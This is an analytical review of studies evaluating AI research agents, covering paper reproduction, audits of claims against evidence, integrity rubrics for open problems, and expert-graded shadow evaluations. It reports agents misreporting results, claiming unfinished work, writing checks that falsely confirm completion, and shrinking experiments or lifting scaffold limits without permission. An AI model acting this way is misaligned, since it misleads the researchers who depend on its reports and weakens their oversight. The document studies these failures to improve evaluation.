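*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) examined this problem by having agents reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning papers. Some agents quietly shrank the datasets or shortened the training. Others replaced a broken component with a lookup of the answers, or tested a method at a scale where its advantage could not appear. Their programs still ran and produced plausible numbers.

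The system Yu and colleagues built to detect such changes, ABE-Ralph, begins by turning a paper into a list of constraints, which they call a contract. Curie also compares a program with a plan before running it, but the agent writes that plan itself. ABE-Ralph takes its constraints from a published paper. One example concerns Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a neural method for finding passages that answer a question. Its contract includes:

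- **The claim.** DPR finds relevant passages better than BM25, a standard method that matches keywords.
- **The data.** The agent must use two named collections of questions.
- **The expected result.** For 78% of questions, a suitable passage should be among the first 20 that DPR finds. Anything from 73% to 80% is acceptable.
- **Grounds for failure.** The reproduction fails if BM25 does as well as DPR or better, or if the two methods receive differently prepared data.
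- **The budget.** The agent has a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory for up to 18 hours.

The agent then looks for the real datasets and existing code, tries the program on five to ten examples and runs the full experiment. The contract also limits how it may solve technical problems. If the computer runs out of memory, for instance, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them from 256×256 to 64×64 pixels, because that would change the experiment.

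Three checks follow. The numerical check requires

sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε

Here m and b are the agent's scores for the method and the baseline, m\* and b\* are the scores in the original paper, and ε is the permitted error. Suppose the agent measures 75% for DPR and 60% for BM25. DPR is still ahead, and its score is 3.8% below the expected 78%, so the result passes if ε is 5%. Next, a language model compares the agent's report with the paper's claims. Finally, a program searches the code for components the method requires.

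The published procedures fall short of this description. The numerical check confirms that the results file has an entry for each dataset and method, but it does not compare the values. The DPR contract lists no required components, so there is nothing for the code search to find. The language model is therefore left to do most of the checking. Yu and colleagues' ablations are consistent with this. Removing the instructions related to the language model's review lowered the average score of the agents' work by 5.5 points from 44.2, while removing those for the numerical check lowered it by 0.7 and those for the code search by 1.6. They conclude that the review matters most, but the other two may do very little in their present form.

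### Five ways to miss the point of a paper

The 30 runs covered 12 areas of machine learning, with one paper per run. Yu and colleagues report that 28 runs (93%) executed robustly, but only 13 passed all three checks. At least 15 runs therefore executed robustly but failed at least one check. The failures fall into five groups, and a run can belong to more than one.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
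| The agent left out or replaced a central part of the method or comparison | 5 | A paper claimed that its image generator was faster than an earlier one, but the agent never ran the earlier one |
| The agent changed the procedure without permission | 6 | A search method needs difficult wrong answers to learn from, and the agent left them out |
| The small scale reversed the conclusion | 4 | A reduced version of an image-analysis network beat the full version when there was little data |
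| The results had unexpected names | 2 | The results file said "acc" instead of "accuracy" |
| The agent did not finish | 16 | The agent tested a language model on one of the required tasks and skipped the others |

These groups differ greatly in importance. A mislabelled results file is a clerical problem, and an unfinished experiment is harmless if the agent says it is unfinished. The more serious problems were a changed method, a changed procedure or a reversed conclusion, which occurred in 12 of the 30 runs.

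The counts are approximate. The software groups failures by searching its check results for phrases such as "from scratch" or "never started". A run counts as clean if it passes ABE-Ralph's own checks. The lookup case is also uncertain, because Yu and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one account, the agent replaced a text generator that would not compile with a lookup of exact answers. In the other, the generator answered from its own memory when the document search failed.

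The run on PEGASUS, a model that summarises documents, is a clearer case. Its developers first trained it on a very large collection of text by removing whole sentences from documents and making the model write them. The paper claims that this preliminary training produces better summaries. To test this claim, an agent has to start from the trained model and compare it with models trained in other ways.

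The agent could not download the trained model, so it started from random weights and trained the network on 50,000 examples, going through them three times. The resulting summaries scored 32% below those of BERT and 55% below those of BART, two earlier language models, which reversed the paper's conclusion. The agent also skipped one of the paper's datasets.

A paper about this run could pass every check in the ScientistOne audit. The scores would reproduce, the references would exist, and the method section would agree with the code if it mentioned the random start. The sentence "PEGASUS performs worse than BART" would follow from two logged numbers. But the experiment removed the pretraining that the original claim was about, so it provides no evidence against that claim. The agent should have reported that it could not run the test.

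An agent can reverse a paper's conclusion through no fault of its own, because some methods are better only with a lot of data or computing power. The Vision Transformer, which classifies images, depends on preliminary training on a very large set of images for the results in its paper. When it was trained only on a small dataset, its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower and an older kind of network beat it. Such a result is likely from the start if the agent has only an 8-gigabyte laptop processor. The DPR contract, which Yu and colleagues generated with GPT-4.1, even permits smaller models, less training and already trained models if the budget requires them, although these changes count as failures when an agent makes them on its own. Before setting such a budget, researchers need to check that the claimed effect can still appear at that size. Replica, the collection of tasks on which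 Faraday trained, leaves this judgement to the agent.

### Matched comparisons

Even a faithful experiment may support a narrower claim than the one in the paper. If an agent adds four components to a program and the program's score goes up, the result shows only that the four together helped. To credit a single component, the agent needs a matched ablation that changes only that component.

XCIENTIST, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first presented in June 2026, has to plan an ablation for every component it proposes. Its programs must include a switch that turns off each component, but *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* explains that a switch is not evidence until the agent has run the comparison. In one project, XCIENTIST developed a memory for language-model agents. The memory scored 0.391 for agreement with reference answers, on a scale from 0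 to 1, compared with 0.306 for an existing memory, and it used 64% less text per question. Some components had no matched comparison, so the system credited the gain only to the memory as a whole.

That gain is somewhat uncertain. The researchers tested 12 versions on the same questions, and the final one scored highest. Choosing the best of 12 scores exaggerates the improvement, although an increase of 0.085 is probably too large to be luck alone.

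In a traffic forecasting project, XCIENTIST changed its design after running matched comparisons. It had added a filter meant to remove information the existing forecasting model already captured. Removing the filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, so the system replaced the filter with a different component. Removing that component raised the error by 0.0042. The complete design lowered the error from 1.588 to 1.556, so the new component accounts for only about an eighth of the improvement. Differences this small can also come from the random seed.

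Removing components one at a time can make useful components look useless. If two components do the same job, the program may work equally well if either one is removed. Removing both at once would reveal that the program needs at least one of them.

It is also easy to remove a component incorrectly. A third project used a neural network to calculate how heat spreads. One part of the network produced a rough solution and other parts refined it. XCIENTIST reported that the first part was essential because the results became far worse without it. But the agent had left that part in place and only skipped its training, so its untrained output was still added to the answer. The agent had also changed the refinement step. Either change could have caused the bad results, so they do not show how the network would perform without the first part.

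The developers found this error in their own audit, which compared claims by XCIENTIST and three other systems with the stored evidence. They call a mismatch between a claim and its evidence *claim drift*. An LLM judge sorted 706 records, each pairing a claim with one kind of evidence the claim needed. The judge could not reach a verdict on 7% of XCIENTIST's records and on 42% to 59% of the other systems'. Confirmed mismatches were rare at this stage. XCIENTIST had three in 362 records, and EvoScientist, one of the other systems, had one in 111.

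The researchers then had a stronger model with web access search for more evidence on the 198 undecided records. It found support for 135 and a mismatch in 35, and left 28 undecided. This suggests that a claim an auditor cannot verify is more likely to be sound than false, and *Beyond fabrication* also warns against treating unverified claims as false. But many of the mismatches were among the undecided records. With these included, the total mismatch rate is about 1% for XCIENTIST and 8% to 19% for the other systems.

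These rates come from XCIENTIST's developers, and each system made different claims, so the comparison is rough. A claim could also be traceable but unsupported. One of XCIENTIST's statements about earlier research led back to a summary that the system had written itself, with no original text behind it. Human reviewers checked 20 of the records and changed six of the automated verdicts, five of them because they found execution records or results that the first audit had lacked. The sixth change came from a disagreement over one sentence. The automated judge had interpreted it as crediting several papers with more than they contained, but the reviewers thought it only named them as the motivation for the work.

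## Into the Unknown: conditions set by scientists for open problems

The audits described so far compare a paper with the agent's own records. They can show that the paper describes its experiments correctly, but not that the experiments answer the scientist's question. Whether they do is easiest to judge when someone already knows the answer, and no one does for an open problem.

Some projects avoid the difficulty by choosing problems with checkable answers. Terminal-Bench's science edition has 70 tasks that researchers contributed from their own work, and its reviewers accept only tasks whose results they can verify objectively. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 68.1% of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*. The University of Michigan's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a proposed public registry of open problems, excludes any problem without a plausible way to verify a solution.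 Scientists can also grade an agent against their own unpublished answer to a question, but then the agent is working on a question they have already answered.

Another approach is to let language models review the papers. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took 201 topics from machine-learning workshops and had two models score agents' work for qualities such as novelty and soundness. For the experiments, they ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten selected tasks. They report fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of cases, often after the agent's code had failed to run.

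*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the open problems but narrows what the judge has to decide. For the study, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories such as Los Alamos, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. They also listed the conditions a follow-up paper would have to meet, so a judge can check each condition without deciding whether the paper is good science.

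The problems come mostly from physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing. About half of them have no single number to improve. In one of these, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong, and it has to work out which experiment would settle that.

### One task: choosing the next measurement

Time at an X-ray facility is scarce, so some laboratories let software decide what to measure. The software takes a few measurements, then uses a statistical method called Kriging to estimate the values in between and the uncertainty of each estimate. A rule called the acquisition strategy then picks the next point to measure. In this task, the agent has to invent an acquisition strategy that reconstructs test functions from fewer measurements than two existing strategies, SMART and gSMART.

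The agent receives the original 2019 paper, the related code and data, and a task specification. It works on a computer with 32 virtual processors, with internet access and no time limit. If it stops early, the researchers restart it up to five times so that it can review and improve its work. The specification lists every condition the judge will use to grade the paper, so an agent cannot fail because of a hidden requirement.

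The agent has to use the software package gpCAM, which supplies the Kriging method and the routine that searches for the best next point. It has to program SMART and gSMART on top of gpCAM and compare all the strategies on the same five test functions. It also has to fit the Kriging model's settings by the same procedure on all five. The fitted values may differ between functions, but the agent may not tune them by hand. The agent is free to choose the acquisition strategy.

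The agent must deliver a paper, the code and the logs. For every strategy, the paper must report the typical error size, a score that combines accuracy with uncertainty, and a curve showing how often the true values fall within the predicted ranges. The records required across the 15 tasks also include timestamped plans written before the evaluation, logs for each random seed and notes on what the agent attempted.

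The target is a substantial speed-up on at least four of the five functions. For example, if SMART and gSMART end with errors of 0.10 and 0.08 after 200 measurements, the new strategy would have to reach 0.08 within 100. Its error would also have to be at least one standard deviation below those of both SMART and gSMART for most of the measurement budgets tested.

### Three conditions and two scoring rules

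Lee and colleagues turn these requirements into two lists of yes-or-no or graded items. One is an integrity rubric, a list of conditions that make a submission untrustworthy if any one fails, whatever its results. In the measurement task, for example, the paper's account of how the agent chose the settings has to match the logs. The other list is specific to the research direction and covers what the follow-up should contain and achieve. Together they give three conditions:

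- **Integrity:** the submission passes the items in the integrity rubric.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records contain everything the task requires.
- **Sufficiency:** the work reaches the scientific standard set for that direction.

For each condition k, the score is the share of items passed:

p_k = (items passed) / (all items for condition k)

A submission meets the condition only if p_k = 1 under strict scoring, or if p_k is at least 90% under the more lenient rule. Lee and colleagues call a submission valid if it meets all three conditions under strict scoring.

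Under strict scoring, an agent that passes each of 20 independent items 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all 20. It would meet the 90% rule, which requires only 18 of the 20, about 92% of the time.

The real rubrics are longer. The counts in *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the benchmark's published verdicts, imply about 79 items per submission, including about 18 integrity items. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of the 79 items, it would produce a valid paper less than 2% of the time and would have about a 77% chance of producing none in 15 attempts. A score of zero in 15 attempts therefore does not distinguish a poor agent from one that gets 19 items out of 20 right.

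Graded items raise the standard further, because only the top grade counts as a pass. In a task on training models of molecular forces, the scientist set a fivefold reduction in a computationally demanding calculation as the target for full credit, and asked for partial credit for reductions of two to five times so that the judge would not treat them like failed attempts. Under strict scoring, these smaller reductions still count as failures.

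### Results for nine agents

Nine agents each wrote one paper per task, for a total of 135 submissions. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times. An item passed overall if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% rule | Completeness, 90% rule | Sufficiency, 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
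| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
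| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete under strict scoring. It also passed on integrity, but no paper met the strict standard for sufficiency.

Only a few of the integrity failures are due to the strict rule. With about 18 items, the 90% rule usually allows one failed item, which raises the number of passes from 21 to 31. All 31 come from the same three agents. The other six agents failed a third or more of the integrity items on average, and none of their 90 papers passed under either rule.

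Failures also cluster in particular papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed slightly fewer integrity items than Claude Opus 5.5, but more of its papers passed every item. If its failures had been independent, about two of its 15 papers would have passed every item, but six did.

The most common integrity violation was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and agents claimed work they had not done in 68. Less often, agents used held-out data during development (23 submissions), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) or misreported the baseline (15). In two submissions, agents presented values typed into the code as computed results.

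In this study, 84% of papers failed on integrity, close to the 80% that Chen and colleagues reported in MLR-Bench, but the two figures measure different things. The MLR-Bench figure counts fabricated or invalid experimental results from one early coding agent on ten tasks. Here, a single inaccurate sentence about the procedure can fail a paper.

On the direction-specific rubrics, 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, 120 did not meet the requirements for the method or procedure, and 83 missed the scientific targets. Missing records are a defect because, without a reliable date on the plan, readers cannot tell whether the agent made its choices before seeing the results. But 52 papers failed for reasons other than the scientific targets, so the strict results understate how much of the science some agents managed.

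Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and found no clear relation between a run's length and its scores. The median run lasted 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Incomplete checks and smaller experiments

To find out why agents fell short despite having so much time, Lee and colleagues examined the traces of 64 submissions for three behaviours they had chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5 marked possible cases, and three of the researchers then checked every label. They agreed at once on 156 of 192 labels and discussed the rest. The sample covers seven of the nine agents, excluding GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

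In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in only six of its 12 runs, while the other six agents did it in all 52 of theirs. In 34 runs, the agent recognised a shortfall and wrote it up instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that all its experiments had finished, but the check was weak because it took its list of experiments from the program that launched them. The agent had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two resolutions, and the launch program included them at only one. The check therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. A check against the original plan would have found the missing runs.

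Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a task on quantum simulation. It had to run its method on four test problems with each of two hardware layouts. Its checking program listed all eight combinations but checked for results from only the second layout, and the agent then marked all eight as passed. It had skipped two of the computationally demanding runs on the first layout on the grounds that they would be equivalent to earlier ones. The task required those runs even if they were equivalent.

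GLM-5.3 reduced the size of an experiment on colour images. The task called for 64 image filters, and the agent wrote that its computer could run the experiment at full scale. It then estimated that six runs would take 30 hours and used 16 filters and fewer, smaller images. The task had no deadline, and the agent never tried a full-scale run to test the estimate. Its final checks covered only the smaller experiment.

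Some of the labels are less convincing. In the measurement task, Claude Opus 4.8 ran most strategies with ten random seeds but ran a fixed grid of points only once. Lee and colleagues count this as reduced scope because the specification called for repeated runs. They also note that the grid is deterministic, so nine more runs would have produced the same result.

The same run had a more serious problem. On one of the five functions, the agent's own analysis program labelled its new strategy a "regression", meaning it did worse than a baseline. The agent noted that gSMART was stronger there but kept the strategy because it did no worse than SMART. It later acknowledged that it had missed the twofold target and finished the paper, calling the result a modest advance. The task was to find a better strategy, and the agent still had time to look for one, although a human researcher might reasonably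 publish such a result.

### A judge that graded its own work

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent. Language models can favour their own writing, so its first place needs support from other evidence. MLR-Bench provides a possible example of this bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored experiments by a coding agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet significantly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but the same gap would appear if Claude were a more lenient judge in general.

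*Beyond fabrication* reports two independent checks. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the submissions. It was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, and the two disagreed on the integrity of eight papers, but both rated OpenAI's agents well above the others. In the second, a simple program that uses no language model tried to match each number in a paper to the right result in the agent's files. On average it confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents.

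Self-preference is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-6 Astra's lead. The total of 21 passes is less reliable, because a different judge might well have passed many more papers. A pass also covers less than it may appear to, because the rubrics contain only two or three items per submission on tracing numbers and the judge mostly checks headline figures. The matching program confirmed only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, although the judge rated that agent's integrity highly. The program misses many numbers that people can trace, so the other 86% are not necessarily wrong.

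Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge because its verdicts were more repeatable than those of Claude Opus 5.5, though they note that a consistent judge can still be wrong. Each model graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same verdict on integrity all four times for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude. Claude was slightly more consistent on individual items, but its changes more often affected items that decided whether a paper passed.

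*Into the Unknown* also compares the judge with scientists who wrote the original papers. These scientists read three anonymous follow-ups, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers split the scientists' answers into separate criticisms and checked whether each one appeared in the rubrics and the judge's verdicts.

| Question to the scientists | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
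|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Does it approach the original paper's quality or impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The decline from top to bottom is plausible because the rubrics cover minimum conditions, not scientific merit. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge had given that paper top marks for its use of the literature because it included comparisons with earlier methods.

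This study supports the rubrics more than the integrity verdicts. It starts from problems that scientists noticed, so it can reveal problems the judge missed but not problems it reported wrongly. Even a judge that failed every item would match every criticism. The scientists also assessed the papers, whereas many integrity items depend on the code and logs. The 100% in the first row is therefore not evidence that all 114 integrity failures were justified.

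### Who wrote the conditions

The scientists described each direction in two or three sentences and listed their constraints. Claude Opus 5 turned this into a specification and two rubrics. The scientists then went through the drafts line by line and made 112 edits. Drafting the rubrics does not seem to have given Claude Opus 5 an advantage, since none of its own papers passed on integrity.

Many of the edits corrected mistakes. The draft of the measurement task was written as if gpCAM already included SMART and gSMART. It also required an improvement on a "vast majority" of the five functions, which the final version defines as at least four. In a task on a quantum algorithm, the draft required counts of three kinds of operation, although the software uses a different set. An agent would have lost credit for omitting numbers that had little meaning for its work.

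The number of edits varies widely between tasks. A task on simulating plasma waves with a quantum chip received 31 edits, while another quantum task received one, which removed trapped-ion computers from a list of examples. A single edit may mean that the draft was good or that the scientist read it quickly. A language model wrote much of the detailed wording, and the conditions count as the scientists' own because they approved them. A second specialist in each field could review the final rubrics and mark any item that a sound paper might reasonably fail.

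### Does a failed item mean dishonesty?

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions that failed on integrity as not honest, but many of the judge's reasons for failing them were less serious than dishonesty. *Beyond fabrication* lists one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Items on whether the paper matched its code failed 52% of the time, but items on typed-in results failed only 1% of the time.

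In the same study, people traced a sample of individual numbers. They found 53 without proper support, of which 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers put the share of such misplaced numbers at 81%. They found no source for the other six, but could not show that the agent had invented any of them, since it might have calculated a value without saving it.

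A misplaced number can seriously mislead readers, even if the agent made an innocent mistake. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method when the score came from the baseline. Another reported a standard deviation as the error. In either case, the agent may have confused two files or picked the better-looking number on purpose, and comparing the paper with the records, as the rubric does, cannot distinguish between the two. Showing intent would take evidence from the trace, such as a step in which the agent noticed the discrepancy and left it in.

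"Untrustworthy" is therefore a better description of a failed paper than "dishonest", and Lee and colleagues define the rubric in those terms. Even "untrustworthy" can be too strong for a paper that fails a single item. Lee and colleagues sort the violations into seven categories, which account for at most two of GPT-6 Astra's four failures. The others may have failed because the judge's four readings split evenly, which counts against the paper. Strict scoring also gives a miscounted seed the same weight as a baseline score presented as the new method's. Grading each failure by whether it could change the paper's conclusion would distinguish minor errors from serious ones.

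## Shadow evaluations: agents graded by the authors of unpublished papers

A rubric for an open problem lists minimum conditions, so a paper can meet all of them and still not be worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could do research that specialists would accept. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and the papers' authors graded the results as they would grade conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their paper.

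The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, because nobody has published it. The graders have spent months on the question, so they can tell whether an idea is new and whether an experiment tests it. However, each evaluation takes days of a specialist's time, which is why the study covers only two papers.

### Automatic scoring and blind review

Kirgis and colleagues see shadow evaluations as a complement to two existing methods. In an automatically scored task, such as those in ResearchGym, the agent tries to improve a score that a program checks. This scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as success. In open-ended research, the agent has to decide what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an approach.

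Blind peer review can assess open-ended work. Reviewers judged The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper this way, and the company Intology used the same method for Zochi. ACL, a leading language-processing conference, accepted Zochi's paper for its main proceedings in 2025. But reviewers are often not specialists in the question, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, does not expect its reviewers to verify every line.

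Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The second figure follows from the first if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers, because each then rejects 12 or 13 of the papers the other accepts. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37, so reviewers do better than chance, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality, especially if the developer submits many papers and announces only the successes.

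### Two questions and six days

One of the two projects, Personas, investigated whether a language model's character traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute helped set up the project.

The other project concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Such models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they received. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and exploit something particular to this kind of model. The original paper's lead author was Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto.

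Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, its own virtual computer and open web access. The agents could check their remaining time and budget at any time, and could send drafts to three outside AI review tools and to a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The original authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

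Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They repaired a fault in the scaffold, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. Even with this help, both papers received clear rejections.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
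| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The reviewers praised the agents for surveying the literature and running hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics processors without human help, and for first hypotheses that resembled the researchers' own early ideas. The Personas agent also produced one result that interested Africa. Earlier work had found that training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

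### How the TabPFN agent lost its way

The TabPFN agent started with its most ambitious idea. Within the first 14 hours, it had considered six approaches and ruled them all out with small experiments. It used real datasets but mostly altered them to simulate a change in the data. With more than 100 hours left, it gave up on the alarm it was asked to build, argued that no such alarm could exist, and set out to write a paper about this negative result.

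Six failures are poor evidence for such a broad claim. If one in five plausible approaches would work, six chosen at random would all be bad about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If each experiment also had only a 50% chance of showing that a good approach works, all six would appear to fail about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

The agent handled the technical side well. It traced the repeated crashes of four rented machines to a missing directory. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse its negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

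The research agent was much worse at responding to criticism. It went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". Its own reviewer agent identified the central flaw, writing that a null result for six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". The research agent narrowed its claims and added caveats, when it could have tried a seventh approach or tested the earlier ones on more realistic data. It submitted the final version two hours before the extended deadline, with 59% of its model credits unspent.

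Nguyen praised the paper's honesty and its thorough list of limitations, but called its main conclusion "a huge leap". The caveats made the paper more accurate but not more useful. They left only the finding that certain signals inside the model did not work, which Nguyen already knew from experience.

The paper also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen considered this either identical to one earlier method or part of another. The alarm's probability of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

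### Five failure modes

From the traces of both projects, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

| Failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of the standard | The agent does not recognise what a publishable study needs | The Personas agent based its study on five hand-picked traits |
| Uncreative problem solving | When a design fails, the agent retreats to a smaller claim instead of finding a better test | Africa noted that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" |
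| Ineffective backtracking | The agent adjusts details but does not abandon a failing project and start again | The TabPFN agent kept the same approach after its first 14 hours |
| Poor awareness of resources | The agent misjudges what it can do with its time and money | One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again |
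| Instruction drift | The agent gradually stops following explicit instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review |

Instruction drift is mainly a problem of rigour, because an experimenter who sets a rule in advance has to keep to it. Software can enforce some rules, such as a page limit, but only if the agent cannot waive them. The scaffold was supposed to stop the agents from writing until they had explored ideas for 48 hours, but a subagent could lift this restriction by judging the exploration sufficient. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

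Uncreative problem solving and ineffective backtracking are problems of judgement. The TabPFN agent could not have learned what to try next from a control or a complete log. Poor awareness of resources is also a problem of judgement, although it affects rigour when an agent runs small experiments and leaves the money for larger ones unspent.

Poor judgement of the standard is partly poor judgement of what would interest other researchers, but some of the reviewers' objections concerned basic experimental design. The Personas agent, for example, trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait by counting typical words. A model trained on cheerful text might use more cheerful words without becoming more cheerful in any deeper sense. Africa also wanted another control, a model trained on ordinary instructions, to show which changes came from the traits and which from training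 in general.

Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the model's raw output and found no significant attempt by either agent to misrepresent experiments. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The agents wrote scripts that reproduced all their results. An audit that only traced numbers to their sources would probably have found little wrong with these papers.

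Better feedback alone might not have helped either. The AI reviewers raised many of the human experts' criticisms but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated major and minor points as similarly important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be good enough to help train better research agents. However, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well in this test.

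### Is the verdict fair?

Two rejections in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%, so the study is too small to show how often agents would fail. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots and a later repeat. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but all five runs addressed the same two questions, and agents may do better on other kinds of research.

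The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but an agent could do that and still answer the question well. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, was a co-author of the original TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that blind grading would be better but consider the papers unambiguously poor. This reply is convincing for the worst flaws, since a reader can see that six failures do not prove a seventh approach impossible without preferring Nguyen's method. It is less convincing for the scores on significance and originality. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the Personas materials so that others can judge, but held back the TabPFN agent's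 paper because the original was still unpublished.

Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and an agent's failure fits that view. They disclose this and included collaborators with other views. Before seeing any results, 12 collaborators predicted the outcome, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Most also expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors and to report results selectively. The agents did neither, and the team credits them for this in the published account.

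The scaffold could also have been at fault. A software conflict forced OpenClaw to restart the TabPFN agent's session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its memory of the project each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN project on the same budgets, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex.

The new agent found a dataset that contained a real change, which was an improvement on the artificial changes in the first attempt. But its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. This time it spent too quickly, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

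The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failure. The instructions could still have caused it, since they were nearly the same in both scaffolds. Both sets of instructions also required a paper, so an agent with nothing worth reporting could not say so and stop. The original authors did not grade the new paper, so there is no third score to compare. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, and several stronger models have appeared since.

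### Matching a human method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, which neither agent had seen, was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access. Each agent's score was its improvement over a strong baseline, divided by SDPO's improvement.

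On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. According to the full report (Owen, 2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, practically no improvement.

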